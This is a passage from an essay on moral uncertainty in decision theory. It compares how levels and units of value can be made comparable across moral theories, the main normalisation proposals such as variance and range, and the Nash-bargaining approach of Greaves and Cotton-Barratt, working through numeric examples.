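Suppose instead that the ranking must stay the same whenever everyone's utility undergoes the same increasing transformation, linear or not. d'Aspremont and Gevers add that people who are indifferent between all the options shouldn't affect the ranking, and they exclude the rule that always favours the best-off. This leaves *leximin*, which compares the lowest utilities and breaks ties by the next lowest, and so on. So sums require only units to be comparable, while maxmin, the first step of leximin, requires only levels to be comparable.

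The result for sums treats people alike, which fits equal credences. Credences of two thirds and one third can be represented by three people, two of whom have the same theory's values. Adding the three people's values then ranks options by the usual weighted average. Maxmin gives the same answer however many copies of a theory there are, so it ignores credences. Szabo and colleagues therefore consider it extremely prone to *fanaticism*, in which a theory that the agent hardly believes determines what she does. They prove that expected value is also fanatical if a theory's stakes are high enough. One of their remedies is to rank options by their median value across theories, weighted by credence. The median can't be fanatical in their sense, but it requires levels of value to be comparable between theories. If three equally credible theories give one option the values (0, 5, 6) and another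 (4, 4, 4), the first has the higher median. Subtracting 3 from every value on the second theory changes the medians to 2 and 4, so the second option then ranks higher.

It may seem possible to compare levels without comparing units, for instance by giving all theories a common zero and leaving their scales free. d’Aspremont and Gevers prove that this fails if the position of the common zero is itself arbitrary. Take any values for two theories and do the following:

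1. Divide the values on theory 2 by 21.
2. Add 1 to every value on both theories.
3. Multiply the values on theory 2 by 21.
4. Subtract 1 from every value on both theories.

Theory 1's utilities are now back to their original values, and theory 2's are 20 higher. So if common shifts and separate rescalings never change a rule's choices, separate shifts can't change them either. By Kenneth Arrow's theorem on social choice, any rule that is unaffected by all of these changes and meets the first two conditions above lets one person decide everything. The Nash product with fixed baselines avoids this result because common shifts can change its choices. In the first example, adding 20 to both theories' utilities makes A worth 24.5 and B worth 24, so the choice switches from B to A.

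Few people would apply maxmin to theories while ignoring credences. A more plausible ambiguity-averse agent has a range of credences and maximises the lowest expected value over that range, but her rule requires even more comparability between theories. Suppose her credence in theory 1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Option A is then worth 3 and option B is worth 4, so she picks B. If theory 2 gains 20, the values become 13 and 10, and she picks A. Squaring every original value on both theories preserves all comparisons of levels, yet she again picks A, which is then worth 30 to B's 16. Her choices therefore depend on how both levels and units compare across theories.

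In their paper on normalisation, MacAskill and colleagues say that only differences in value need to be comparable between theories, and that their approach could be made to work for imprecise credences. These two remarks are compatible if the agent minimises expected regret over her range of credences, but not if she maximises the lowest expected value.

### Putting theories on a common scale

A *normalisation* is a method of choosing the numbers for each theory so that all the theories share a scale. Most proposals make some statistic of the values equal across theories:

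| Proposal | What it makes equal | Does it supply levels? |
|---|---|---|
| Range (Ted Lockhart) | The best values and the worst values | Yes |
| Mean and minimum (Sen) | The worst value, and its distance from the average | Yes |
| Maximum and mean (Andrew Sepielli) | The best value and the average | Yes |
| Variance | The average squared distance from the mean | No |
| Mean absolute deviation | The average distance from the median | No |
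| Mean difference | The average distance between two options | No |

The top three supply levels because they fix two points on each theory's scale. If we use only the distance between those points, they supply only units. Sen and Sepielli each made their proposal to show that Lockhart's rule, or its equivalent for people, had equally symmetrical rivals, not as a recommendation.

MacAskill and colleagues argue for variance from a principle of "equal say", under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence on the agent's choices. They reject the proposals based on the mean and one extreme because those can give one theory more influence than its mirror image for no apparent reason. This happens, for example, when a few options are terrible on one theory and a few are wonderful on the other.

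One objection to equalizing the ranges of moral theories is that it gives too much weight to theories that put almost every option into one of two classes. Suppose Sophie has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99 per cent in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. If the ranges are equal, a lie on the absolutist theory is as bad as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one, so she shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. Equalizing variance instead gives the absolutist theory less weight, because its values are mostly at the two ends of its range, while most utilitarian values lie close together.

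Two formal arguments support variance normalisation. In the first, a theory is a point in space with one coordinate for each option. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on expected value, so another theory's distance from the nearest such theory is a natural measure of its influence. With straight-line distance, this measure is proportional to the standard deviation. Other measures of distance lead to the range or the mean absolute deviation. The second argument concerns how much a tiny increase in the agent's credence in a theory improves her choices by that theory's own standard. Only variance normalisation makes this improvement equal for all theories. If we count how often the increase changes her choice, ignoring the stakes, we get the mean difference instead.

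These arguments make variance a reasonable default, but they rest on one of several interpretations of influence. A collaborator on the research wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work had in a sense failed because no normalisation was a clear winner.

A normalisation also needs a set of options over which to calculate the statistic. Using only the options on the current menu can produce cyclic choices. When the menu has two options, normalisation makes the difference between them equally large on every theory, so the agent chooses the option favoured by theories with more total credence. If three equally credible theories rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, the agent therefore chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

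*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes another problem with menus. A grant-maker has, say, equal credence in a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The last two columns show each application's average variance-normalised value before and after a proposal for painful research on rats arrives.

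| Application | All creatures | Humans only | Without the rat research | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor people | 10 | 10 | 2.34 | 1.23 |
| Promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.35 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Rat research | −50 | 0 | – | −0.88 |

Nobody would fund the rat research, but adding it as an option moves the grant from eradicating the disease to cash. It stretches the range of values on the theory that counts all creatures, so normalisation shrinks the differences between the other three options on that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out of the variance calculation any option that another beats on at least one theory and matches or beats on the rest. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to include every option the agent might ever face, weighted by how likely she initially thought she was to face it. This prevents the cycles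 and allows some decisions to matter more on one theory than on another, but it is very hard to do in practice.

### Where normalisation leaves the levels

Variance normalisation doesn't make levels comparable between theories, because adding a constant to a theory's values doesn't change their variance. MacAskill and colleagues mention that one could also set every theory's mean to zero, which would give standard scores. This doesn't affect which option maximises expected value, but it can change which option maxmin selects. In the example of A and B, suppose that both theories have the same variance over all the options the agent might face. The values on theory 1 have a mean of 8 and a minimum of 0, while those on theory 2 have a mean of −2 and a minimum of −3.

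| Levels | A | B | Expected value picks | Maxmin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | A | B |
| Averages set to zero | (2, 2) | (−4, 6) | A | A |
| Worst options set to zero | (10, 3) | (4, 7) | A | B |

The argument from distance doesn't help here, because it treats all theories without preferences as having no influence, and under maxmin they can have a great deal. If every option is worth −100 on one theory and more than that on every other, then every option has a minimum of −100 and the agent is indifferent between all of them. Leximin solves this problem by comparing the next lowest values. It doesn't help when the theory with the lowest values has slight preferences, because those preferences then determine every choice.

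Range normalisation supplies levels, but it makes the best option on the menu equally good on every theory. Maxmin then always agrees with minimax regret, as it did with acts and states. An agent who wanted a cautious rule that differs from minimax regret would have to get her levels from somewhere else.

### Bargaining between theories

Adding 20 changed the Nash product in the first example because the disagreement point stayed at zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt define the disagreement point so that it moves with the theory. Adding 20 to theory 2's utilities then also raises its baseline by 20, so every gain stays the same. Tripling those utilities triples the gains, which multiplies every option's product by the same factor. The Nash product therefore requires a baseline for each theory, but not common units or levels.

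The baseline could be the value of doing nothing, the value of the worst available option, or the value of a lottery that picks a theory according to the agent's credences and follows it. With the worst-option baseline, A's gains are (6, 0) and B's are (0, 4), so both products are zero. If the agent can randomise and picks A with probability q, the gains are 6q and 4(1 − q), and the best q equals her credence in theory 1. That credence is 1/2 here, so she flips a fair coin. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that whenever two theories disagree about two options, the best probability for each option equals her credence in the theory that prefers it.

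Taking logarithms turns the Nash product into a credence-weighted average:

p₁ log(v₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(v₂ − d₂)

This is the smooth rule with a logarithmic φ, applied to theories instead of candidate distributions. Multiplying one theory's gains by a constant adds the same amount to every option's score, so enormous stakes throughout a theory can't increase its influence, as they can under expected value.

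A badly placed baseline can still let an unlikely theory determine the choice. Suppose the agent's credence in theory 2 is only 1 per cent. One option gains 1,001 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and the other gains 1,000 and 2. The options differ by 1 on each theory, but the product is higher for the second option because 2 is double 1, while 1,001 is only 0.1 per cent more than 1,000. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain this in terms of bargaining power, since theory 1 has so much to lose from disagreement that it is in a weak position.

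One can also use the product to merge theories into a single scale. *Geometric merging* takes the weighted geometric mean of the theories' gains for every option and lottery, which gives a full ranking instead of only a best choice. The agent can merge in stages and get the same answer as merging all the theories at once, because the exponents multiply. For example, with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, she can merge the first two theories with equal weights, then merge the result, at a weight of 0.6, with the third.

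Geometric merging is itself a kind of maxmin rule. Let g₁ and g₂ be an option's gains, both positive, and let w₁ and w₂ be positive rates for converting each theory's units into a common one. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means,

g₁^p₁ × g₂^p₂ = min over w₁, w₂ of [p₁w₁g₁ + p₂w₂g₂], where w₁^p₁ × w₂^p₂ = 1

For gains of 10 and 20 and equal credences, the least favourable exchange rates are 1.41 and 0.71, and the value is 14.1. The agent behaves as if she had precise credences but no idea how the theories' units compare, and judged each option at the exchange rates worst for it. Rescaling each theory's utilities separately doesn't change her choices, because it only relabels the rates.

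This doubt about exchange rates can lead to worse results on both theories when she makes decisions one at a time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone with equal credence in total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. The donation matters far more on the utilitarian theory, and the killing far more on the commonsense one. If she considers the decisions together, maximizing the Nash product leads to the compromise of letting two die and donating to prevent extinction, which is worth 9 on each theory. If she considers them separately, it leads her to flip a coin for each, and her expected value on each theory is 0. Maximizing expected value with fixed units would lead to the compromise either way.

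### Is caution between theories reasonable?

Philosophers have written very little about ambiguity aversion across moral theories. Most of the debate concerns risk, where credences are precise. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision under normative uncertainty*, show that there are several ways to maximise expected value when an agent is unsure about both facts and values, and that these recommend different attitudes to risk. In a 2018 working paper of the same title, they conditionally defend a version that takes its attitude to risk from the moral theories. They object that the ordinary version overrides the agent's beliefs about which attitude to risk is correct. The same objection would presumably apply to adding ambiguity aversion that doesn't come from the theories. On this view, an agent should be cautious to the extent that she thinks caution is morally right.

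Dietrich and Jabarian also compare uncertainty about values with the original position, an imagined situation in which people choose principles for society without knowing who they will be. John Harsanyi argued that these people should maximise average utility, and John Rawls that they should give priority to the worst-off position. Maxmin across theories is the counterpart of Rawls's answer, but it is harder to apply because moral theories share no list of goods like the income, rights and opportunities that Rawls could use to compare positions.

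Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reject the caution built into the Nash product. They consider a donor who is unsure whether poverty or animal suffering matters more, and for whom every extra dollar given to a cause adds the same value on each theory. The Nash product supports splitting the money, as many donors want to. But it ranks a lottery that gives the whole sum to one cause just as highly, which few of those donors would accept. The objection also applies to maxmin, which likewise uses only an option's expected value on each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected value with a suitable normalisation, and think the best case for bargaining is that it resists fanaticism somewhat better.

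Another approach is to avoid comparing theories. Carr (2020), in *Normative uncertainty without theories*, generalises expected utility to an agent who cares about whatever is in fact valuable, under that description, instead of weighing the values of rival theories.

The case for ambiguity aversion seems stronger here than for urns in one respect, because nobody can count how often a moral theory has turned out to be true. A precise credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism looks more like a guess than a measurement. But the usual cautious rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected value, requires comparable levels, and even most defenders of comparison between theories claim only that units are comparable. An agent who accepts that units are comparable but not levels could instead minimise her highest expected regret. With credences between 0.3 and 0.7, her highest expected regret is 2.8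 for option A and 4.2 for option B, so she picks A, and adding 20 to all of theory 2's utilities makes no difference. The drawback, as before, is that her choice depends on the menu.
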